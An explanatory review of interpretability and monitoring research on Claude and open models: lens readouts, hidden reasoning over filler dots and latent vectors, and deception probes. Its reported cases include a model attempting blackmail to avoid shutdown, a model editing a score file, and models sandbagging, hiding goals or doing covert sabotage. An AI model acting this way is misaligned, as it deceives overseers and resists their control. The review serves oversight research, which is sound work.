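The lens can also find planned words. After the line "The soldier marched into the night," the lens showed "fight" when the model was starting the next line, which it wrote as "Prepared to face the coming fight." When the researchers swapped "fight" for "light" at every position, the line ended with "morning light." The edit changed "coming" to "morning" before the rhyme, so the planned word was shaping the words that led up to it.

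In an example closer to a decision, the researchers gave the model a history of choices between A and B, told it that the last choice, A, had made it happy or sad, and asked for a single letter. Before the model answered, the lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy case and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these signals reversed the choice in both cases. The lens revealed both the choice and a simple reason for it, while a probe for A or B would have revealed only the choice.

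### 21, 42 and 49

Calculating (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 involves two intermediate values, 21 and 42, before the answer, 49. When Claude Opus 4.5 did this without writing out the steps, all three numbers began to rise in the lens's rankings after the first third of the network. They separated around layer 71 on a scale of 100. 21 reached the top first, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 took over only in the final layers. Patching experiments showed that the values also affected the calculation at these depths.

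Unlike an answer probe, this readout can distinguish the route through 21 and 42 from multiplying out the bracket or recalling the whole sum. The values also appear in the expected order, unlike the facts in Liu and colleagues' four-step questions. The two results are compatible, because all three numbers were read from one position with one tool, and a sum gives a model fewer associations to guess from than a question about famous people does. But the order is convincing mainly because the patching results match it.

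The model can work through intermediate steps while writing about something else. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", though neither number appeared in the text.

To test how much models depend on these signals, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to write. Doing this over a wide band of layers brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero but had almost no effect on multiple-choice questions or sentiment classification. On grade-school math, accuracy fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced the ones it would have held internally.

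The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. The researchers take no position on whether Claude experiences anything. Anthropic published a shorter account, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), alongside invited comments from experts in neuroscience, philosophy and interpretability. It also released code and a demonstration that outsiders can use to test the method on open models, but they can't repeat the Claude experiments without access to Claude's internal states.

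### Looking for reasons behind bad behaviour

An overseer is more likely to care about a model's motives than about the middle facts in a multi-step question. The researchers also applied the lens to a staged scenario in which Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, before it wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

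Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. The share of runs in which it wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%. A monitor that gave only the verdict "no blackmail" would have been right about every original run, but it would not have shown that the model behaved well partly because it had recognised a test, which someone deciding whether to deploy the model needs to know.

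In another test, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. The word is suggestive, but the model may have intended to manipulate someone or merely represented its action as manipulation. The researchers didn't remove the signal in this test to see whether the behaviour changed, as they did in the blackmail scenario.

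They also examined a model that other researchers had trained to please the biased reward models used in its training and to hide this aim. At the start of its replies, the lens showed "reward" and "bias" even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens didn't show them in the trained one. This is encouraging for screening, although the hidden aim happened to have one-word names.

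Developers might use the same signals to change behaviour. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to write an ethical reflection when someone interrupted a task to ask for one. They then tested it, without interruptions, on writing reports about software bugs that an agent had invented. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real. After the training, the lens showed words such as "ethical" and "truth" before the report began, and removing the directions for those words raised the score to 0.22. On a second honesty test, removing them undid only part of the improvement.

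### What the lens misses

Each direction in the Jacobian lens stands for one token. A concept without a one-token name may appear in pieces, as "prompt injection" does, or not appear clearly. The researchers have developed versions for longer phrases but expect these can be improved.

The lens also lists words without showing how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" fit together in only one sensible way, but "debts", "postcode" and "refuse" might mean that the model is refusing an applicant because of the postcode, or that it is noting the postcode is irrelevant. The list is also short. Typically about 25 directions are active at once, and when the model read a long list of unrelated words, only around six of them were present at any point, so a long argument with many separate parts may never be visible all at once.

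Some readings make no sense to people, and the researchers don't know whether these are noise or real content. Their failed attempts to exchange one concept for another are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Number words had the weakest signals, and exchanging them worked least well. The model may handle small numbers where the lens doesn't detect them, or it may represent them in a direction that doesn't match their names.

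The most serious gap for oversight is in tasks that a model performs automatically. When a Claude model continues a passage with short lines, it breaks each new line at about the right width, so it must track their length somehow. Yet the lens showed no numbers during this task. When the researchers replaced every count in the forties with one in the sixties, the line breaks did not move.

When the model was asked directly how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed its answer from "46" to "65". When it was asked for only the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The model had the information all along, but the lens showed it only when the question required the model to report it or reason with it.

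The "Spanish" signal failed in a slightly different way, because it appeared even when the model didn't use it to continue the passage. So the lens may show a word the model isn't using, or miss a calculation that matters. The researchers warn that it could also miss a harmful behaviour that training had reinforced until it became automatic. They recommend the lens as one of several auditing tools and don't claim that it would reveal every sophisticated plan.

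## Recovering steps when nothing readable is written

When a readout of hidden states misses a step, an overseer can often look for it in the model's chain of thought. That doesn't work if the model works on a problem while writing only meaningless tokens, such as a row of dots, or while passing vectors to itself and writing nothing. In both cases, the hidden states are the only place to find the steps.

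### Working over a row of dots

A *filler token*, such as a dot or the next number in a count, carries no information about the problem. Filler can still help because the model computes new hidden states at every token, and later tokens can use them. Twenty-five dots give the model 25 more places to work out and store values before it answers.

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that commercial models gained nothing when dots replaced their chain of thought, but Ryan Greenblatt reported gains in several newer closed models from Google and Anthropic. On questions that chain three facts, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34%. Outsiders can't read the hidden states of those models, so *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), which recounts this history, studied two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

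They told the models to answer immediately and placed filler between the question and the answer. This was the effect on accuracy:

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% to 72% | not reported |
| Two facts | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% to 24% | 27% to 36% |
| A letter of an unstated name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% to 70% | 69% to 75% |
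| Chained equations | bec = 50, cad = 2bec − 21; what is 2cad − 29? | 31% to 61% | 18% to 36% |

(Kimi K2 got a slightly easier version of the equations.)

Dots, counting and the alphabet helped about equally as filler on the first task, while scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question didn't help, which makes sense because the model can't work on a question it hasn't received yet. Another very large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

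A model can also write the filler itself. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a later model trained to reason in writing, examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It followed the format in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations was 29% without filler, 39% with 25 dots and 46% when it counted to 25. The only text available to a monitor would have been the dots or the counting.

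### Where each value appears

Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and filler position to find out what the models computed over the filler, and recorded how often the highest-ranked number was one of the two addends or their sum. In DeepSeek V3, on two-fact questions with ten dots, the first addend was easiest to read near the start of the filler and the second a few dots later. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. At the best position and layer for each, the highest-ranked number was the first addend in 79% of correctly answered questions, the second in 58% and the sum in 88%. The Jacobian lens gave almost the same results.

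On the equations, by contrast, the model without filler worked through the values at the answer position, with the earlier steps in earlier layers. With dots, the values appeared in the same order by layer but were spread over many positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before it was written. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the computation over the dots looked more like the model's ordinary single pass than like a written solution, though they compared the patterns by eye and on only one task. An overseer therefore can't assume that the first dot holds the first step and the second dot holds the second.

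To test whether the model used these values, Brauer and colleagues applied a form of patching. They replaced the vectors that later positions read from the filler with those from another question, the donor. In one test, the two questions added the same number to different facts, so a model that relied entirely on the filler would give the donor's answer.

With 100 dots, the transplant raised the donor's answer from 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%. The filler affects the answer, since these changes favoured the donor's number in particular. But the original question was still in the prompt, and the model could evidently draw on it.

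A more precise test used two-fact questions that differed only in the first addend. The lens had often found that addend at 12 of the 53 filler positions. Transplanting only those 12 produced 93% of the rise in rank that came from transplanting all 53, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect. The lens had therefore identified the positions where the value influenced the answer.

### Decoding the filler without labels

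In these tests the researchers knew which numbers to look for, but an overseer usually won't. Brauer and colleagues therefore built a procedure that needs no labelled examples and no training:

1. Run the model and save its hidden states at every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens in the second half of the layers. From each token's probability, subtract its average probability at the same layer and position across all the questions.
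3. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position, add up each token's scores, and list the top 50.
4. Give the list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

In symbols, the score of token v on question e is roughly

score_e(v) = Σ_(ℓ,p) [P_e(v at layer ℓ, position p) − average P(v at ℓ, p)]

The subtraction removes tokens that appear whatever the question is. If "Answer" has a probability of 0.30 at some position in every question, it scores zero there. If "93" has a probability of 0.20 in this question and 0.01 on average, it scores 0.19.

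One list began with the Chinese word for boron, followed by "Neptune", "filler" and "93". It also had "5", "Np" and "uranium" further down. The model was evidently adding 5 and 93, the atomic numbers of boron and neptunium. A judge could recognise this even though some tokens were irrelevant.

The next table shows how often the procedure recovered the intermediate value on questions the model answered correctly. For two-fact questions, the procedure had to find both addends. A value counts as recovered in the first results column if it was among the two top-ranked tokens of the relevant kind, and in the second if it was among the judge's top two guesses.

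| Task and model | Without a judge | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One fact, DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two facts, DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two facts, Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter, DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter, Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Equations, DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

When the judge received the list from a different question, it was right only about 1% of the time, which suggests it wasn't just guessing from general knowledge. Removing every token that wasn't a number cut its score on DeepSeek V3's two-fact questions from 82% to 36%, about the same as using no judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two addends with random numbers cut it to 39%. The judge therefore needed both the numbers and the names of the elements. It did not improve the score on the equations, where the variable names are made up and offer no such help.

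This works well for public facts like atomic numbers. A judge would probably do worse if the values came from a company's private records, because it couldn't match the numbers to the names. The judge's instructions also included a hint, because they specified one number, two numbers, or a thing such as a person or place. An overseer who doesn't know how many steps to expect couldn't give this hint.

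The procedure also recovers some steps much better than others. In the equation example, the steps are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129. Across all the equations, the middle value, here 79, was among the top two numbers 82% of the time, the next product 61% and the first product 11%. Adding the scores over all layers and positions discards the order in which the values appeared, so an overseer who got the list "79, 158, 100" would still have to work out how the numbers fit together.

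### Wrong sums with the right addends

The procedure is most useful when the model gets a sum wrong. Suppose DeepSeek V3 has to add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, 74 and 6, and is about to answer 82. A perfect readout of the answer gives 82, but it can't show whether the model recalled a wrong atomic number or recalled both correctly and added them incorrectly.

Brauer and colleagues found that the addends were usually there. With ten dots, both addends were among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 55% of the questions it got wrong, compared with 34% of those it got right. For Kimi K2, the rates were 82% and 72%. When a model adds correctly, the sum also ranks high and can push an addend out of the top two, so the higher rates on wrong answers don't mean that the models recalled the facts better. The correct sum was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 22% of the questions it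 got right and 2% of those it got wrong.

As expected, the correct sum is missing when the answer is wrong. Finding both addends is more informative, because it suggests that the model had both facts but failed to combine them. An overseer could add the two decoded numbers and compare the result with the model's answer.

The models failed differently on other tasks. On questions about capital cities, the intermediate city was among DeepSeek V3's top two word tokens in 58% of correct answers and 48% of wrong ones. For Kimi K2, the rates were 58% and 42%. In some of the wrong answers, the model had probably not recalled the city. The same readout can therefore help a developer tell whether a model failed to recall something or recalled it but failed to use it.

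### Models that pass vectors to themselves

Filler at least leaves some text on the page. A *latent reasoning model* replaces its written steps with vectors. Ordinarily, only the token a model picks becomes its next input, which throws away most of what its final hidden state contained. In *Coconut*, a method from 2024, the hidden state itself becomes the next input:

next input = h_t

A later method, *CODI*, first passes the hidden state through a small trained network g:

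next input = g(h_t)

A special token starts this process. After a fixed number of vectors, often six, another special token ends it and the model writes its answer as usual.

Both methods learn from written solutions. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its steps, then replaces those steps with vectors in stages until none are written. CODI trains one model to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors, and makes its hidden state just before the answer similar in the two cases.

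Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, first checked whether latent reasoning models need their vectors. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and the larger Llama 3.2 1B. Two of their three datasets test logic with invented categories. For example, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. The third contains arithmetic word problems.

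The models had to answer after zero to six vectors. On the logic problems, they almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed 47% to 98% of it before their answers stopped changing. Replacing each vector with its average over many problems, which removes anything specific to the current problem, changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic problems but lowered it by 6 to 32 points on arithmetic.

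This undermines a popular account of Coconut, that its vectors explore many chains of categories in parallel. The model may do some searching while it reads the question, but it doesn't need the vectors to do that. In one of the logic datasets, it may not need to search at all. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that always moving to the category with the most links solves every problem in that dataset.

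They also trained models that could answer immediately, write their reasoning or use vectors. On the logic problems, using vectors was at most 0.3 points better than answering immediately. The advantage that earlier studies found probably came from training on written solutions, which the models that answered immediately were not trained on. Even on arithmetic, vectors gained at most 5.9 points over an immediate answer. An overseer should therefore check that a model needs its vectors for a task before looking for reasoning in them.

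### Finding the steps in arithmetic

Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for the expected steps on the arithmetic problems. In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to solve a crossword and 5 to solve a sudoku, and she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They used the logit lens to turn each vector into tokens and kept the top ten. In a Coconut model, these included 30 at one vector, 40 at a later one and 70 at the end.

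They automated the search by working backwards from the final answer, requiring the numbers used in each step to appear earlier than its result. When numbers from the question were also allowed as inputs, they found at least one complete solution in 65% to 93% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model. As a control, they searched for the steps of five unrelated problems of the same length and found at least one set in only 2% to 8% of cases.

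The rate depends heavily on the allowance for numbers in the question. Without that allowance, it fell from 93% to 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2, and from at least 65% to between 8% and 17% for the other three models. Their vectors mostly held the results of steps, not the numbers that went into them. Allowing those numbers is reasonable because the model can look them up in the question, but it makes the test easier. In a two-step problem, the search may have to find only one intermediate result.

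Some of the misses came from the search itself. In one problem, the Coconut version of GPT-2 seems to have represented 30% as "30", while the expected solution contained 30/100. In another, it seems to have added three numbers in one step where the expected solution took two. Still, longer solutions were harder to find. The rate at which the search found them fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with the Coconut version of GPT-2, and from 85% to 20% with the CODI version.

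The search also found complete correct solutions in 24% to 36% of the problems that the models got wrong. In one, Bailey receives $5 a week for eight weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The model worked out 5 × 8 = 40, but then ranked 140 above the correct 60, as if it had added 40 to 100. Because 60 was still among the top ten tokens, the search counted the solution as found. Finding the right steps among those tokens therefore doesn't show that the model followed them.

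### Checking a step by changing the question

A monitor can't search for a solution that nobody knows. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second method assumes that the top number at each vector is the result of a step, then lists the simple calculations that could have produced it. To choose between them, it changes the numbers in the question and runs the model again.

For example, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, and the question asks for that total. One vector showed 17, which could have come from 22 − 5 or from 5 + 22 − 10. The two explanations make different predictions:

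| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | The vector showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The evidence favours 22 − 5. The method then linked the result, 17, to 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, the model's answer.

For the Coconut version of GPT-2, this produced a full set of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass only one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The stricter figure is more meaningful because a wrong explanation can easily pass once, as 5 + 22 − 10 did in the first row.

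The method succeeded up to 62 percentage points less often when this model's answer was wrong. That could make it useful as an alarm, since an overseer who can't find verifiable steps has a reason to distrust the answer. But it requires a small set of possible operations, and numbers that are all different and fit in one token. Only 460 of the 1,319 test problems were suitable.

These checks show what a vector responds to, but the model might not use that vector when it answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe don't claim that the models use the recovered steps. They cite earlier patching experiments, which confirmed that a CODI model needed the two intermediate results of three-step problems, stored in its third and fifth vectors.

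### Long chains lose their early steps

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested much longer calculations. They trained a three-layer CODI model to start with one number, then repeatedly multiply by the next number in a list and add 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s_t = (s_(t−1) × x_t + 1) mod 50, with s_1 = x_1

For the list 3, 4, 7, the first step gives 13. The second gives 92, which leaves 42.

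In two-step problems like this one, the middle value was readable at all six vectors, while the last number in the list went more or less directly to the position where the model answered. Liang and Pan then changed the second number in the list and tried to restore the original answers by patching in hidden states from the original run. Patching at the token that starts the latent reasoning could restore every answer. Patching at the first vector restored about 80% and at the second about 70%, but patching later vectors restored none. A value can therefore be readable in places where replacing it does not change the answer.

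In three-step problems, both middle values were readable. With four or more steps, the lens and the probes could reliably read only the last one or two middle values. This was still true with 31 steps, and giving the model up to 20 vectors didn't make the earlier values readable.

The values may be missing because of how the model solved the task rather than because the readout is weak. When the multiplier shares a factor d with 50, d states lead to the same result. Multiplying by 10, for instance, reduces 50 possible states to five. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 share a factor with 50, so the last such multiplier in a long list is on average less than one step from the end. Much of the information from earlier steps therefore no longer affects the answer, and the model can do well by relying mostly on the last few steps.

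Remainders after division by a prime number such as 41 don't have this property. Each multiplication keeps different states distinct, so the result depends on every earlier step. With these remainders, the model's accuracy dropped sharply and even the last intermediate value became unreadable. Liang and Pan found a similar contrast in a task without arithmetic, where they could directly control whether each step merged different states.

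An overseer who can't read an early step doesn't know whether the model skipped it, merged it with others or stored it in a form the tool can't read. If the overseer needs to know how the model used the first item in a long application, a clear reading of the model's last two steps won't help.

### Readable vectors that the model may not need

Even a clear pattern may have little to do with latent reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) compared Coconut and CODI with a control model. The control went through the same staged training as Coconut but had fixed, learned placeholder tokens where Coconut passes vectors forward. On a logic task, the control showed the same apparent search through the categories. On arithmetic, its placeholders revealed the expected intermediate results more often than CODI's vectors did, although CODI answered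 far more problems correctly.

This comparison shows that a model can produce the values without passing any vectors forward, so the readable pattern isn't evidence for that mechanism. It doesn't prove that the values are useless, because the model can still compute at the placeholder positions, as it can with filler.

Aswal and colleagues then removed the vectors or placeholders and measured accuracy again:

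| Model | Logic, with them | Logic, without | Arithmetic, with them | Arithmetic, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |

The logic results agree with those of Dilgren and Wiegreffe. On arithmetic, Coconut and CODI clearly relied on their vectors, but a Coconut model whose training had mixed up the stages scored 39.1% without them and 30.8% with them.

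A model that can do without its vectors may still be influenced by them. On the logic task, Coconut's answers changed when Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions in its vectors that most affected its errors. Amplifying random directions had much less effect. They therefore argue that the vectors' influence is a matter of degree, and that researchers should measure it before interpreting what they can read from the vectors.

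Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, measured the influence of single vectors by setting one at a time to zero. On arithmetic, zeroing a vector changed 10% to 20% of answers, or more, in several models. On commonsense questions, it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some vectors mattered much more than others, and models built on stronger base models were less sensitive overall.

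The researchers also traced how changing one step affected the answer the model favoured at later steps. In written reasoning, each step mostly affected the next. When the steps were vectors, the influence often skipped steps, and in Coconut it tended to run from early vectors straight to the last. A monitor that decoded six vectors and presented them as a six-line argument could therefore suggest connections that the model didn't make.

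A harsher test replaces the model's vectors with vectors from a different question. In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) ran this test on MMLU with Coconut versions of four open models. None lost more than 3.4 points of accuracy, and the version built on Llama 3 8B went from 60.9% to 61.0%. When they swapped written reasoning between questions instead, the corresponding model's accuracy fell from 62.8% to 43.4%. They conclude that the vectors are placeholders and not a record of reasoning.

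That conclusion seems too broad. They trained their models on one of the logic datasets where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the vectors unnecessary, then tested the models on general-knowledge questions. That training would have done little to make the models use their vectors. On arithmetic, by contrast, Coconut lost most of its accuracy without them.

### How far the successes might extend

Only one of the two groups of successes is limited to small models. Dilgren and Wiegreffe recovered steps only from models with up to about a billion parameters, while Brauer and colleagues worked with models of 671 billion and a trillion. With CODI, moving from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model changed the share of verified solutions by at most 8 points, but with Coconut it lowered the share by up to 49 points. Two comparisons can't establish a trend, but they give no reason to expect larger latent reasoning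 models to be easier to read.

Training on written solutions probably matters more. When Liang and Pan removed only the part of CODI's training that matches hidden states between the two modes, the late values stayed readable, but those values disappeared when they also stopped training the model to write solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that such training may also explain their own success. They point to concurrent work in which models that learned latent reasoning from scratch searched through categories in parallel, while models adapted from ordinary language models did not. If a company trained a model to reason in vectors without showing it written steps, the model might solve problems in an unfamiliar way, and the logit lens might then reveal nothing recognisable.

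Filler is different because neither DeepSeek V3 nor Kimi K2 was specially trained to use it. They seem to have used the same kinds of internal values as in an ordinary answer, which may be why an ordinary tool could read them. But nobody in that study had trained a model to hide its work. Brauer and colleagues limit their claims to models that aren't trying to evade the monitor, and leave open whether the procedure would still work after training that rewarded evasion.

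All the recovered steps were also things with short names, such as numbers, elements and cities. A goal or an intention to deceive might not correspond to any single word, although a judge might infer it from related words.

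## Running a monitor that gives only a verdict

Developers who monitor deployed models for deception or misuse mostly use monitors that produce one score for a verdict such as "lying" or "harmful request", without trying to recover the model's reasoning steps. Someone then has to decide what to do when the score is high.

### Training a probe on falsehoods

The strongest results for deception so far are in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the research organisation FAR.AI. Deception usually implies intent, which is hard to establish, so the researchers looked for responses containing a *knowing falsehood*, meaning at least one statement that the model believes is false. This narrower definition excludes responses that mislead people using only true statements.

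To label training examples, Hollinsworth and colleagues had to know what the model believed. Sometimes the transcript is enough to tell. If a tool reports that three tests failed and the model tells the user that every test passed, anyone who reads the whole transcript can see the falsehood. They call this a *contextual* falsehood. If a model denies having a hidden goal, the transcript doesn't show whether it is lying, because that depends on whether the model has the goal and knows it. They call this an *introspective* falsehood.

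They assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of them containing a falsehood, and trained their probes on about 153,000. They used only cases where the transcript or common knowledge could establish whether a statement was true. About three-quarters came from existing datasets, and to these they added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that was either truthful or false. The training data therefore included lies followed by confessions and honest answers followed by false confessions.

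They compared four designs. The simplest trains a linear probe at each of six layers and averages the results. The second replaces the linear probes with small neural networks. The other two also combine information from many tokens. One compresses the hidden states at each token into a short vector, then uses the average of these vectors and the way their entries vary together. The other, the *axial* probe, is the most flexible of the four. It is a small transformer that combines information across tokens and then across layers.

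A lie detector can't monitor an agent's actions unless the agent makes a claim about them. After each action, the researchers therefore inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They wrote in the answer "No", scored the hidden states, and repeated this with "Yes":

contrast = score with "No" − score with "Yes"

If the agent has been secretly working on something else, "No" is false and "Yes" is true. The scores might then be 0.9 for "No" and 0.2 for "Yes", a contrast of 0.7. For an honest agent, they might be 0.1 and 0.8, a contrast of −0.7.

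In SHADE-Arena, an agent does an ordinary task and, in some runs, also has secret instructions to complete a side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 there, against 0.977 for the best text monitor of the agent's actions. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

These small gaps understate the practical difference, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and an operator can only use the ones with few false alarms. When both were set to flag 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on Qwen3.5-397B caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after the side task had begun than a text monitor using Kimi K3 did. The text monitors couldn't see the agent's written reasoning, though, so the comparison doesn't show that probes beat a monitor that can.

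The agent's prompt contained the secret instructions, which the text monitors couldn't see but which could affect the agent's hidden states. The probe might therefore have been detecting the instructions instead of the sabotage. But the researchers counted the agent's steps before it began the side task as innocent, so a probe that responded only to the instructions would have raised false alarms on all those steps.

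### The same denial from two models

A verdict is most valuable when reading the output isn't enough to tell whether a model is misbehaving. To create such cases, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. All eight were versions of Qwen3.6-27B, and each had a hidden goal or behaviour that it denied when asked. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had built seven of them for *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute.

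In one test, two of these models both denied having a particular goal. One had the goal and was lying, and the other was telling the truth. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so a reader would have had no basis for telling the lies from the honest denials. The axial probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. At a threshold the researchers had set on other data, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

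The hidden states came from two different models, so the probe might have responded to a difference between them unrelated to lying. A second comparison rules this out by using one model at a time and comparing its denials of the goal it has with its denials of goals it doesn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for two models trained to believe that the user was a woman or a man. The questions differ in this comparison, so their wording might affect the result, but wording can't explain the result of the first comparison.

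The probe's AUROC was only 0.63 on the eighth model, which deliberately underperforms on maths questions asked in English. It rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that without such an example, the model may not believe that it underperforms, in which case its denial isn't a lie. This is plausible, but the example also puts evidence of the falsehood into the transcript, and the probes had been trained on falsehoods of that kind. The model may therefore have been lying in both cases, and the probe may have missed the lie when it was harder to detect.

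Another model steered customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when its instructions identified them as enterprise customers. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this hidden goal to enterprise customers, with 2% false alarms. It flagged only 2% of the denials to free-tier customers, so an auditor who questioned the model only as a free-tier customer would have missed the goal. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for these customers, one that "believes" it has no hidden goal.

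Detecting hidden goals may not require reading hidden states. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. On the sabotage tasks, however, the best probes caught more cases than the model's own report did at the same false alarm rate.

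### Where lie detectors did worse

Cooney and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion a few months earlier. They argued that many model organisms in earlier studies might not have been lying, since a model trained to say something false may come to believe it or may just repeat it automatically. For example, one model that was supposed to believe its user was a woman assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. They therefore trained 13 models that stated their hidden belief in their written reasoning and denied it in their answers.

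The scores here are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing gives 0.5. When models lied because a prompt told them to, two activation probes scored 0.85 and 0.81. On the models trained to lie, the probes' scores fell to 0.52 and 0.65. A detector based on the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions fell from 0.85 to 0.50. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only cases where the belief was visible in that reasoning.

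The probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained liars, so lies tended to score higher than honest answers. But the researchers had set the thresholds on ordinary requests, and these were in the wrong place for the trained liars. Hollinsworth and colleagues got a median AUROC of about 0.91 on a largely overlapping set of models. They attribute their success to larger and more varied training data and more flexible probes. They may be right, although the two studies also asked different questions and used different sets of transcripts.

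Cooney and colleagues describe a "weak hope" that a lie detector can be one useful auditing tool among several, even if it responds to misbehaviour in general. Their "strong hope", which they thought was far out of reach, is that a detector could support confident claims about what a model believes, such as a claim that there is at least a 95% chance that it "does not believe it has goal G". The later results make the strong hope more likely to be achievable, but such a claim might apply only narrowly. For the Bird Labs model, it could be true in conversations with free customers, and the model would still lie about its goal to enterprise customers.

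Models that nobody trained as an experiment are a more natural test. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied two censored Qwen3 models that often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests but sometimes give correct ones, so they evidently know the facts. One way to detect the false answers was to show the censored model its own answer as if another model had written it and ask whether it was accurate. This worked almost as well as asking an uncensored model. Linear probes did about as well as this method on the 8-billion-parameter model and worse on the 32-billion one.

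Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same 90 questions and reported AUROCs of at least 0.98 for all their probes on every model except the smallest. However, they tested only answers that a judge had rated as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive, while Casademunt and colleagues also included less extreme answers. Ambiguous answers are harder to classify, and a deployed monitor will have to handle many of them.

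### Predicting an unsafe answer from unfinished reasoning

A verdict can also be a prediction of what the model will do. Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, gave harmful requests to open reasoning models and tried to predict from the reasoning whether the final response would be safe. The reasoning text was often misleading. In one case, a model reasoned that the task was illegal and that it should not respond, then gave the harmful instructions anyway.

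A linear probe on the hidden states identified safe responses better than readers of the reasoning text did. On three sets of harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter model, the probe reached F1 scores of 0.69 to 0.74, while GPT-4.1-nano, reading the same reasoning without training examples, scored 0.51 to 0.55. Seven graduate students judged 60 cases and did worse than a probe trained on only 100 examples. The students who studied those examples beforehand did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they learned to rely on irrelevant cues such as the length of the reasoning.

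The probe worked before the reasoning was finished. Its F1 score rose steadily from about 0.5 with none of the reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.8 with all of it. Chan and colleagues judged its predictions reliable after about half the reasoning. An operator could stop the model at that point and prevent the harmful response.

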